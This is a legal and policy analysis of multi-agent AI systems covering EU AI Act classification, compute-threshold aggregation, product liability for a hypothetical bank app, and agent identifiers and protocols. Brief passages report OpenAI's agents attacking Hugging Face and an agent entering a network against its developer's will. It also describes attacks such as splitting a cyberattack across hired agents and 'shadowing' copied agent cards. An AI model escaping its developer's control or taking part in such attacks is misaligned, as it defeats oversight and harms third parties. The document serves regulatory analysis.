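Suppose the investment bank uses its four agents to decide on personal loans. Agent C turns applicants' records into tables, Agent D calculates ratios from the tables, and Agent A recommends approval or refusal. On its own, Agent C might be exempt from the high-risk duties, because the AI Act exempts narrow procedural tasks and its recitals give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. Under the draft, Agent C loses that exemption because it is part of a combination that influences the decision. If Agent B also compiles a daily news digest for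 the bank's staff, that function can stay outside the high-risk system as long as it is "genuinely separable" and contributes nothing to the loan decisions.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also still appeared to be a draft in October 2026. The consultation ran until 23 July, and in September the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described them as awaiting formal adoption, without giving a date. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded predicts adoption by the end of the year.

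The rule also applies only to systems with a purpose listed in Annex III. The European Commission calls that list exhaustive and treats the intended purpose as the only relevant test. For example, a system that assesses individuals' creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that assesses companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets is not. If the bank switched its four agents from personal loans to company loans, they would still be one system, but the high-risk duties would no longer apply.

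The rule also does not add together the models' training compute. The European Commission limits the guidelines to high-risk classification under Article 6, which concerns systems. The 10^25 FLOP presumption is in Article 51, which concerns models. The bank's combination would therefore be one system under Article 6 but four separate models under Article 51, each trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Correcting the compute count

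Pistillo and Villalobos, writing while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, describe several ways a model's capability can grow faster than the compute the law counts. For each, they propose a correction to how compute is counted.

The executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. The first remedy would count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute. This figure was based on a finding that fine-tuning with 14.4 per cent of the original compute raised performance by about 2 per cent, which was statistically significant. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would then pass the 10^26 threshold if its developer fine-tuned it with another 1.4 × 10^25. California's law has since gone further by counting all of a developer's own fine-tuning.

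The other remedies are more unusual, because they would have regulators allow for compute that a developer saved. Pistillo and Villalobos give the size of each saving but no formula. If regulators treated the savings as multipliers, the count for a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would change as follows:

| Technique | Saving to allow for | Adjusted count (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse: training a new model with the help of an existing one, as in distillation | Up to about 10 times | Up to 3 × 10^25 |
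| Expansion: enlarging a trained model instead of starting again | 20 to 76 per cent | 3.75 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Inference at 100 to 1,000 times the compute-optimal level | About 100 times | About 3 × 10^26 |
| Inference at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times that level, for maths and coding | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^28 |

(If expansion saves a share s of the compute, a model that took C would have taken C / (1 − s) from scratch. At 76 per cent, that is about 4.2 times as much.)

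These corrections address a real weakness, but they would make the count much less certain. An expanded model could be well below the EU threshold or above it, depending on which end of the range a regulator chose. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings. The correction for inference also depends on how much inference customers use, so a developer could not know before training, or even at release, whether its model would pass the threshold. Knowing this early is one of the main reasons for using training compute as the measure.

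All these remedies also apply to one model at a time. Pistillo and Villalobos mention scaffolding only as a subject for further research, and they do not propose adding up separate models that work side by side. California's vetoed SB 1047 came slightly closer because, as they describe it, the bill treated a copy of a covered model "combined with other software" as a derivative of that model. It could therefore have applied to some products built around a very large model, but not to a group of only smaller models.

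### How older laws add the pieces together

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that run very large online platforms. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper only if it has a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union, among other conditions. A company whose messaging service has 60 million users might split it into two services with 30 million each to stay below the threshold.

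Article 13 forbids companies to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" their services in order to circumvent the thresholds, whether by contractual, commercial, technical or other means. The Commission can still designate a company that does this as a gatekeeper. This second provision is more useful because the company gains nothing from splitting its services, even if it is never fined. The Commission can also demand the information it needs as soon as it suspects a split.

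The words "in order to" make the company's purpose relevant, but other parts of the act reduce the need to prove it. The act defines a company to include every business it directly or indirectly controls, so moving revenue to a subsidiary does not bring the company below the thresholds. The Commission can also designate a company that is below the thresholds after a market investigation, which it tries to finish within 12 months.

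A rule against splitting works only if one company controls all the pieces and can produce the relevant figures, and a regulator has the power to demand them. An AI regulator could have all of this for a system with a single operator, but would have much less for a network of unrelated companies. The agents in that network might also be entirely different by the end of a 12-month investigation.

American law on cash offers a way to deal with transactions split into pieces that no single institution sees in full. Banks must report cash transactions above a threshold that has been $10,000 for decades. Treasury regulations require a bank to add together the deposits it knows one person made on the same business day. Someone who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon therefore triggers a report, whatever the reason for the two trips.

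US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer could avoid the report by using several banks or waiting a day, so section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code makes it a crime to structure transactions to evade the requirement, even if the money was earned honestly. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a gambler who had paid a casino with cashier's cheques, which he bought from different banks for less than $10,000 each. He knew about the reporting requirement, but the government had not proved he knew that structuring was itself illegal. Congress removed the need to prove that knowledge later the same year, though prosecutors must still prove that the defendant intended to avoid the report.

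The American approach thus adds transactions together automatically when one bank can see them all, and relies on proof of intent when a customer has spread them out. It depends on banks knowing their customers and keeping records, and on amounts that can be added exactly. Two deposits of $6,000 make $12,000, but two models trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each are not equivalent to one trained with 6 × 10^24. The law also requires someone to have arranged the transactions, so two strangers who each deposit $6,000 have not structured anything.

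### A sample rule for AI

An aggregation rule for AI could borrow from all of these:

1. If one party, or several parties with a common plan, choose two or more models and arrange for one model's output to feed into another's work on the same task, the models count as one combination.
2. The count is the total training compute of the distinct models in the combination. Any training they share counts once.
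3. If the total exceeds the threshold, the party that chose the models must notify the regulator and test the combination for the most serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
4. These duties apply whatever the party intended. Splitting a system in order to avoid them carries an additional penalty.
5. If a supplier does not disclose a model's training compute, the regulator may use an estimate.

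The link in clause 1 resembles the one in the Commission's draft but omits the list of purposes. Clause 4 separates automatic addition from deliberate evasion, as the American rules do. Clause 5 resembles a provision of the Digital Markets Act that lets the Commission designate a company based on the available information if the company withholds the rest.

The rule clearly covers the bank when it chooses and runs all four agents, each on a different model. The models total 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so in the EU the bank would have to test the combination even if it only used the agents to write reports on listed companies. It could do this because it controls every part. With a threshold of 10^26, as in California, the bank would need 34 models of this size before the rule applied. If all the agents ran on copies of one model, the rule would not apply, however good the orchestrating program was.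 The rule would discourage splitting, but it would not measure what orchestration adds.

The rule also applies if the bank keeps Agent A and buys the other three from suppliers under contract, provided that the bank designed the division of labour. The bank would need to know which model each supplier uses and roughly how much compute went into it. It would also need to know when a supplier changes models, since a larger model could push the total over the threshold. The contracts could require suppliers to provide this information.

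Other chains would escape such a rule. If the bank buys finished reports from a research firm, the firm chose the models and the bank is an ordinary customer. If the firm buys its figures from a data company that uses someone else's document-reading service, each business may know only its immediate supplier, and they may share no common plan even though there is a contract at every step. A regulator could make each business pass on the details of its models, but this would burden many companies that buy software without knowing or caring whether it contains a model.

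The rule fails for an open network because nobody chose the whole combination of agents. The network's total training compute might be 6 × 10^24 FLOP for one report and 2 × 10^25 for the next, and the bank could not calculate either figure because it sees only the first agent it pays. The law could make the bank responsible for that agent, but this would leave out the rest of the network. Victims of harm from such a network would have to rely on liability law, which does not always require a common plan.

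However, an open network would not protect somebody who had a plan. An attacker might hire ten strangers' agents, each to do a harmless-looking piece of one cyberattack. The strangers have no common plan, but the attacker chose the pieces and arranged for them to work together, much as a customer can structure deposits at banks that know nothing about it. Clause 4 would apply if the attacker was avoiding the duties on purpose, but finding the attacker would be difficult, and the attack might be over by then.

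### Would it sweep in ordinary software?

Many ordinary products contain several models, so a rule that added up every model in a product would cover far too much. Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 together took about 1.55 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Under such a rule, a start-up that merely let customers choose between the two would exceed the EU threshold.

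Clause 1 excludes this product because the two models never work on the same task. The Commission's exception for separable functions has a similar effect. The exclusion has a drawback, because sending each task to the most suitable model is central to the patchwork hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues. A product that sent whole requests to different models could become very general, yet the rule would apply only if it divided a single request among them.

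Plenty of harmless software divides requests among several models. A customer-service product might use one model to transcribe a call, another to draft a reply and a third to check the reply for rudeness. If the model that drafts replies is already above the 10^25 threshold, the combined total is too, and every business that adds transcription to a frontier model would have to notify the regulator. Lawmakers could exempt combinations that exceed the threshold only because of one large model, whose provider already has to assess it. But this could also exempt dangerous pairs of a strong and a weaker model, like the one that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested.

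The objection is serious because most of the combinations the rule covered would probably be no more dangerous than their best member. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, using a team instead of a single agent made almost no difference on average. A business could reduce the burden by first comparing the combination with its best single model on a few dangerous tasks and stopping if it found no improvement. Even so, a small software company would need expertise that few such companies have, and it might have to repeat the test whenever it changed a model.

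A narrower rule would apply only to models that one developer, or companies under common control, trained to work together. Most software companies train no large models, so they would have no obligations under it. The rule would cover a developer that trained eight specialised models with 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP in total and sold them as one product, even if the developer kept the models separable to avoid having them count as a single model. It would not cover systems built from other companies' models, such as the bank's and Johan Land's.

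The narrow version is easy enough to apply that it is worth having, and developers would gain nothing by deliberately splitting a system. It probably closes only a small gap, though, because few developers would accept a less capable product just to avoid an evaluation. Systems like the bank's are likely to be more common, but extending the rule to them would require many needless tests for each dangerous combination detected.

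## Who is liable when an assembled system causes harm

Liability law determines who pays after harm occurs. It has no compute threshold, so it can apply to agent networks that the frontier rules leave out. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to test a combination of agents before selling it, even if no regulator requires it. But liability works only if victims can find somebody to sue, prove their case and collect the money.

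### One failure and two losses

Suppose the investment bank turns its four agents into an app for private clients. One client asks for a report on a company whose shares she owns, and lets the app search her laptop, where she keeps the company's old accounts. When two files have the same name, Agent C marks the older one as superseded. Agent D deletes superseded files so that it doesn't count the same figures twice. Both behaviours are in the agents' specifications, and each is sensible on its own. But the company gave its accounts the same file name every year, so Agent D deletes all except the latest. Agent A then reports that the company is healthy, although its profits have fallen for years. Cameras also reuse file names, so the app deletes several hundred of the client's family photographs.

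The client keeps her shares because of the report and loses €40,000 when the company fails. She also pays a specialist €1,500 to recover the photographs. Every agent worked as specified, and the fault lies in how they fit together.

### What the EU's new directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. A claimant does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Under the directive, software counts as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter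 service after 9 December 2026.

The client can probably recover the €1,500 but not the €40,000. The directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* makes the same distinction, placing an injury caused by a defective self-driving car within product liability but a language model's bad career advice outside it. National law determines whether the client gets anything for the distress of losing her photographs.

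Business losses are mostly excluded too. If the client had also used the photographs for her work, even occasionally, she could not claim for them. Only natural persons can claim compensation, so a company like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, would need another legal basis for its claim.

To claim the €40,000, the client has to rely on her contract with the bank, national negligence law or the rules on financial services. Nannini and colleagues note that a finance agent falls under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, if it gives investment advice. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, but formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Each country therefore still sets its own rules for those claims.

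### Who pays at each link

If the bank runs all four agents itself, it is the manufacturer of the app and has to pay for the deleted photographs. It cannot exclude this liability in its terms of service, and a warning would not make a defective app safe. The bank would be just as liable if an outsider had exploited a security flaw to delete the photographs.

The bank's best defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the bank knew. Running the four agents on a laptop full of ordinary files would have revealed the problem, so the defence should fail here. It would be stronger if the defect were a rare interaction among hundreds of agents. National law may remove the defence for specific types of product.

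In the contracted chain, the agents the bank buys are components of its product. An agent's maker is liable if the agent was defective and made the whole product defective. The suppliers of Agents C and D can argue in defence, under Article 11, that the defect came from the bank's design. If they succeed, the bank alone would pay, as the manufacturer of the whole product.

If Agent D's supplier ignored its own specification, however, the bank and the supplier are jointly and severally liable, meaning the client can demand the full amount from either. Whoever pays can try to recover a share from the other under national law. The European Parliament and Council let small software companies agree with the bank in advance that it will not seek a share from them, but the client can still demand the full amount from a small supplier.

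Free software released outside commercial activity is exempt. If Agent C runs on such a model, the client cannot sue the model's developer, but the bank is still responsible for the model as part of its app.

A company can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying another company's product and then supplying it. Suppose a broker takes the bank's app, gives it the power to trade and offers it to its own customers. If the bank didn't authorise the change, the broker is liable as the manufacturer of the new version, except for damage related to parts it didn't modify. Where no more specific safety rules apply, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Training compute is not part of this test, so building a scaffold can make a company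 liable as the manufacturer of the resulting product even though it does not make the company the provider of the model under the AI Act's one-third rule.

The open network is harder to classify. Suppose Agent A hires a stranger's agent to do the calculations, and that agent deletes the photographs. The bank is responsible for components that others connect to its product only if it authorises or consents to the connection. According to the directive's recitals, merely making a connection technically possible is not consent. The bank could argue that it did only that. The client could reply that the bank did much more, because it built Agent A to find and pay other agents. No court has decided the point.

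The client also has a separate argument. A court judging whether a product is safe must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. So an Agent A that gives unknown agents permission to delete a client's files is arguably defective in itself. Even in an open network, a victim who is a customer of an established business therefore has a realistic claim. But if a fifth or sixth agent deletes the files of somebody with no connection to the bank, that person may not know which business to sue.

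An agent may also enter a network without its developer's permission, as OpenAI's agents did during testing. Gianmarco Gori, the Brussels legal researcher, told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of its product against its will, and questioned whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough. The recital on this defence refers to someone other than the manufacturer causing the product to leave the manufacturing process. A person who stole the model would fit that description, but an agent that got out by itself probably would not. The developer could still argue that it had never placed the agent on the market or put it into service.

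If nobody is liable, or everyone liable is insolvent, member states may compensate victims from a fund, preferably one that taxpayers do not finance. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that at a hearing in April, a representative of Germany's federation of consumer organisations suggested such a fund, modelled on the one that protects package holidaymakers, if future incidents show a need.

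### Evidence and national differences

The client has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the bank to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it must first compile. The court presumes a defect if the bank refuses, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Deleting photographs while writing a financial report looks like an obvious malfunction. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the client shows the defect or link is likely. The bank can rebut any of these presumptions.

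For this client, the rules remove much of the need to find out which agent failed, because the whole app is the product. The presumption about breaches helps her less, because the app has no high-risk purpose and the AI Act therefore imposes few safety requirements that it could have breached. The lack of a duty to test the agents in combination thus weakens liability as well as oversight.

Member states must transpose the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counts only Hungary and Croatia as finished and finds no significant progress in 13 countries. The count omits Germany, which published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The directive is meant to produce the same rules across member states, but Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found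 in June that national drafts diverged. Finland and Sweden, for example, have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for difficulty of proof.

Germany's act is particularly useful for contracted chains, because courts can order third parties such as suppliers to disclose evidence. But a supplier may refuse in order to protect its trade secrets, and its refusal does not create a presumption against the bank.

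Italy has gone further for AI with Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September. It applies to contractual and other claims for damage from the use of an AI system, so it could help the client with her €40,000. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* explains that courts can order the other party or a third party to disclose system logs and risk documents. When a claim rests on a breach of the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused the damage. The decree does not introduce strict liability, and its presumption is likewise weak for systems with few duties under the Act. A third party that refuses to disclose evidence risks a penalty of only €1,500 to €10,000.

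Britain may follow the EU in treating software and AI systems as products. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed this in October 2026, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The Commission's final report is due in late 2027.

### Negligence, products and agency in the United States

American liability law comes mainly from state courts. In a negligence case, the client has to show that the bank owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her loss. A well-known formula from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, treats an omitted precaution as negligent if

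B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the bank has 10,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,500 worth of data. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × $1,500 = $150,000. If moving files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them would have cost the bank $20,000, its failure to do so was negligent. The difficulty is that the bank must have been able to foresee the danger, and the interaction between Agents C and D was not obvious from either specification. The client would argue that testing them together was itself a reasonable precaution.

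Product liability can apply without proof of carelessness, though courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let the case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The court also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, because she alleged that Google had helped integrate its model into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains an early decision by one trial court.

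The claim against Google reflects a general American rule on components. A supplier is liable if its component was defective, or if it took a substantial part in integrating the component and the integration made the finished product defective. A company that sold Agent D off the shelf would therefore face little risk of liability, while one that sent engineers to help the bank connect it would face more. This is awkward because the help might have prevented the accident. American product liability, like Europe's, generally excludes purely financial losses.

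The law of agency makes a principal responsible for certain acts of its agents, but a software agent is not a legal agent. The American Law Institute's influential summary of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The bank therefore cannot avoid liability by calling Agent D an independent contractor. But the company that supplies the software can be a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to argue that Workday acted as employers' agent when its software rejected candidates for them. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the case. *Mobley* concerns discrimination law, so it does not settle who pays for deleted files.

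California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products nationwide. It would make a company that deploys a system liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, much as the EU directive does.

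### Why it is hard to find the agent responsible

After the bank has paid the client, it may want its suppliers to contribute, and then it matters which agent failed. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could identify that agent from a system's records. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems trying to answer practical questions. Most of the systems came from a program that assembles a team for each question, and one was a carefully built team of five specialists.

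Three experts first worked out the correct answers, which took about 84 hours in total. They looked for the decisive error, meaning the earliest action whose correction would have turned failure into success, assuming the later steps went right. In the first round, each expert was unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels, and the three discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o search the records for errors in three ways. It read the whole record at once, read one step at a time until it spotted a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the record contained the error. The averages below combine results for both kinds of system, both with and without the correct answer to the original question available.

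| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The two figures that Nugteren cites therefore come from different methods. Reading the whole record was the best method for finding the agent, but it was worse than guessing at finding the decisive step. On the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did not consistently do better.

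Newer models may well do better, so the exact figures matter less than the nature of the task. The investigators also had complete records, which are not available in most lawsuits. In an American civil case, the client must show that her account is more likely than not to be true. A method that names the right agent just over half the time would barely help her do so, even if a court accepted it as evidence.

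The definition of a decisive error also fits the case of the deleted photographs badly. The loss would not have happened if Agent C had labelled the files differently or if Agent D had left them alone. Choosing the earliest error would blame Agent C simply because it acted first. A court would also ask what each supplier promised and who decided to combine the agents, and the record of the agents' actions may not contain either answer.

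### Five ways to assign the loss

Tomašev and colleagues call the difficulty of tracing responsibility through a large group of agents a "problem of many hands". Lawmakers could respond by changing who pays for the harm. The table applies five possible rules to the deleted photographs.

| Rule | Single-operator system | Contracted chain | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the orchestrating party | Bank | Bank, with possible contributions from suppliers | Whoever set the first agent to work |
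| Liability for whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply | Bank | Probably the bank | Unclear in advance, possibly the directory |
| Shared liability | Bank | Bank and suppliers | Every participant that the client can find |
| The collective treated as a company | Bank | Bank and suppliers, unless they form a joint company | The network's own assets, if it has any |
| Compulsory insurance | Bank's insurer | The insurers of the bank and suppliers | The insurer of an identified agent, or a common fund |

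*Strict liability for the orchestrating party* would make the bank pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. The EU directive already produces this result for the photographs. A broader rule could also cover business victims and financial losses. In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for something similar, with strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Payments would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some economic losses. The Commission instead based its 2022 proposal on fault.

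The rule is easy to apply when one party clearly runs the orchestrating program. In an open network, Agent A may delegate to an agent that delegates to three more, so several parties are orchestrating. If each were liable for the part of the task it delegated, the client could claim against the bank first, and the bank could then pursue the next party in the chain. This approach depends on good records, and the claims would stop at the first party that nobody can identify.

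*Liability for whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply* is an idea associated with the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In the example, Agent D's supplier could have changed its program for very little money, but it would have had to know that a customer would combine Agent D with another agent's labels and let it operate freely on a private laptop. The bank already knew this, so it could prevent the harm more cheaply if we include the cost of finding out. The rule gives the incentive to the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but a court can apply it only after a detailed investigation. In an open network, each participant could reasonably expect that somebody else could prevent the harm more cheaply. The best candidate might be the company that runs the directory, if there is one, because it could refuse to list agents whose owners it cannot identify.

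*Shared liability* can take two forms. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the full amount from any one participant. Under proportionate liability, each participant pays only its own share. If six strangers' agents contributed equally to a €1,500 loss and the client can identify the owners of only four, she recovers €1,000 under proportionate liability and the full €1,500 under joint and several liability. However, joint and several liability may be harsh on small participants. If the loss were much larger, a programmer whose agent earned two cents for a search could owe thousands of euros, and many would leave the network or hide their identity to avoid that risk.

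*Treating the collective as a company* would let the victim sue the network itself. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. This approach requires a pool of money and a stable membership, and an open network that forms for an hour has neither. Owners could also use the new entity to protect their own assets. American courts can instead apply partnership law, which is older and covers groups without a formal structure. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a federal court in California held that a blockchain organisation run by token holders could be a general partnership, and that large investors might be liable as its partners. This might fit a decentralized training project whose members vote and share profits, but it does not fit strangers who each sell one small service, because they are not in business together.

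*Compulsory insurance* is meant to ensure that there is money to collect. It does not determine who is responsible, so a legislature has to combine it with one of the other rules. A company with assets of €25,000 can lose no more than that in a lawsuit, however much damage its agents do, so liability alone gives it little reason to prevent a disaster. An insurer would charge the company more for dangerous practices. Italy's decree lets victims sue a liability insurer directly, which makes existing cover more useful.

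Insurers would have trouble setting premiums for combinations that change daily and have no claims history. Their losses might also come all at once, because thousands of agents can run on copies of the same flawed model. Tomašev and colleagues propose a substitute that could work between strangers. An agent would deposit a bond before taking on a high-consequence task, and would lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found that it acted maliciously or negligently. This would deter careless operators, but it would not pay for the photographs, because neither Agent C nor Agent D was malicious or negligent. To cover this kind of harm, a bond would have to be payable without fault.

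Strict liability for the orchestrating party, backed by insurance, is probably the best of these rules for the single-operator system and the contracted chain. The orchestrating party chose the combination and can test it, and victims do not have to reconstruct what happened inside the system. This rule is also the best starting point for open networks, but there it depends on owners being traceable.

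### Would it favour large firms or foreign ones?

Strict liability for the party that orchestrates the agents could concentrate the market among the companies that already have the most capable models. A large bank can pay an occasional claim, while a start-up that assembles the same agents might not survive one. The large firm may also build all its agents itself to avoid disputes with suppliers. Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry raised a related concern at the Bundestag hearing. He thought the government's product liability bill went further than EU law required, lacked safeguards for trade secrets, and could make products more expensive and harm Germany as a place to do business.

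Insurance and caps on damages can reduce the burden on small firms, though a cap leaves victims of a very large accident to bear any losses above it. A legislature could also limit strict liability to harm caused by agents that can delete files, move money or otherwise act on the world. But exempting small firms altogether would be risky, because a start-up can assemble a dangerous system as easily as a bank can. Liability also favours firms that test well, and some of those will be small.

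An orchestrating company might instead move to a country with weaker rules. This gives it limited protection from product liability, because the EU directive applies to products on the Union market wherever their makers are. If the manufacturer is abroad, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and sometimes a distributor or an online platform. The victim's position is weakest when a European user obtains software directly from a foreign website, because there may be no importer to sue. Even a victim who wins in court may be unable to collect from a company with no assets in Europe. But if a European bank hired the foreign company's agent, the victim can still pursue the bank, which gives the bank a reason to ask for proof of insurance before hiring the agent.

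## Registers, identifiers and incident reports for agent networks

Making the orchestrating party pay for harm works only if someone can find that party. To prevent harm, a regulator also needs to know which agents exist, who is responsible for each, which ones worked together on a task, and what they did. A company can record all of this for its own agents. But according to Nugteren, when agents belong to several companies, providers currently cannot reconstruct which of them took part in an interaction.

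### What an identifier contains and who issues it

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. If 10,000 clients use the investment bank's app, there are at least 10,000 instances of Agent A, and an attacker may have hijacked only one of them. Similarly, an aircraft's tail number identifies a particular aircraft and leads to its maintenance history and to information about every aircraft of the same type.

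The ID consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string, such as a code for the system followed by one for the instance. The attributes can be any useful facts about the instance. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the developer's published description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. In high-stakes uses, the ID might also include the user's identity, in a form that only authorities could read.

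The company that runs the agent for its users would issue the ID, because it can see when a new session begins. If its own software joins several instances, it can also give the group a separate ID with links to the members. But if a customer joins two instances with a program on the customer's own computer, the company may see only two unrelated sessions. The scheme therefore labels groups most reliably when one company runs everything, which is also when a regulator could most easily get the information by asking the company.

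### Checking an ID and tracing an action

Suppose Agent A is about to hire a stranger's agent, and the two exchange IDs. Agent A has to check that nobody altered the other agent's ID on the way, that the company named in it issued it, and that it wasn't copied from another agent. The encryption that secures websites already prevents alteration. A digital signature shows who issued the ID, because the issuer creates it with a secret key and anyone can check it with the matching public key. To prevent copying, the issuer could bind the ID cryptographically to the agent's outputs, much as the existing C2PA standard binds a statement of origin to a photograph.

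An ID can pass all these checks and still contain false information. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card it published with the original.

The ID also has to lead to a person or a company. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding. Somebody verifies the person's or company's identity and links it to the agent or its actions. The name does not have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it when there is a legal reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

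The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues uses an example about scam calls to show how tracing would work. A user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents through several AI companies. The telephone company asks each sub-agent for its ID before connecting its call and stores the ID in the call record. When victims complain, the police find the ID, which identifies the AI company that ran the sub-agent and links to the agent that created it. With a warrant for the companies' logs, the police can follow these links back to the first agent and its user.

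Chan and colleagues concede that the police could perhaps trace the sub-agents through their internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. The method also fails if the user runs the sub-agents on private machines and gives them no IDs, unless the telephone company refuses to connect agents without IDs.

The same kind of tracing could help the bank's client find out whose agent deleted her photographs, provided that her laptop recorded the agent's ID. She would still have to work out whether that agent or an earlier one made the mistake, which is hard even with complete records.

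### What the agent protocols already record

The Agent2Agent and Model Context Protocol standards already carry some of the information a regulator would need. An agent that uses Agent2Agent publishes an "agent card" at a standard web address. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the card's fields, which include the agent's name, version, skills and connection details. The card can also name the company providing the agent and carry a digital signature, but specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists both as optional. The card has no standard field for the model the agent runs on, so a regulator could not normally use it to check whether that model is below a compute threshold.

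Agent2Agent messages are more useful as records. Each message has its own ID and can also carry IDs for the task and the wider conversation, so an investigator can work out which exchanges belonged together.

Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the signature on an agent's card shows nobody has tampered with the card, but the user still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it. In an attack called shadowing, somebody copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address that receives the work. There is no standard register of agents, so developers rely on known addresses and on catalogues they choose themselves. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) counted 65 organisations that publish an agent card, but only ten of them publish one that software following the standard can read.

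Since a revision in July 2026, each Model Context Protocol request to a tool or data source can include the name and version of the program that sent it, as an example on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog shows. The program "should" identify itself but does not have to. A name alone is weak evidence because an attacker can easily copy it. An access token, which a program obtains with a user's permission, is better evidence because it can be traced to an account. But as Chan and colleagues point out in a 2025 paper, such tokens work for a single service, so they cannot link an agent's actions across services or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

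The July revision also removed the protocol's session identifier, which had grouped a program's requests to the same server. It partly makes up for this with standard fields for a trace code that travels with a request from one program to the next. MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* says these fields let monitoring software follow the traffic from end to end.

| What a regulator needs to know | Agent2Agent | Model Context Protocol |
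|---|---|---|
| Which agents exist | Cards at standard web addresses, but no standard register | The name and version of the program that sent a request, if it gives them |
| Who answers for each agent | The provider's name and a signature, both optional | An access token that leads to an account, if the service uses one |
| Which agents worked together | IDs for messages, tasks and conversations | A trace code that can travel with a request |
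| What happened | Messages and results, if the parties keep them | Tool requests and results, if the parties keep them |

These records are scattered, so an investigator would have to get the logs from every company and match them. Ghumare describes a request that passes from one agent to another and then through a gateway to outside tools, with separate monitoring at each layer. Still, most of the necessary fields exist, so lawmakers could take an easy first step by requiring operators in sensitive fields to name themselves on the card, sign it, and keep the message and task IDs for a fixed period. Nugteren wants European standards bodies to go further and develop verifiable agent identifiers and common rules for logs across providers.

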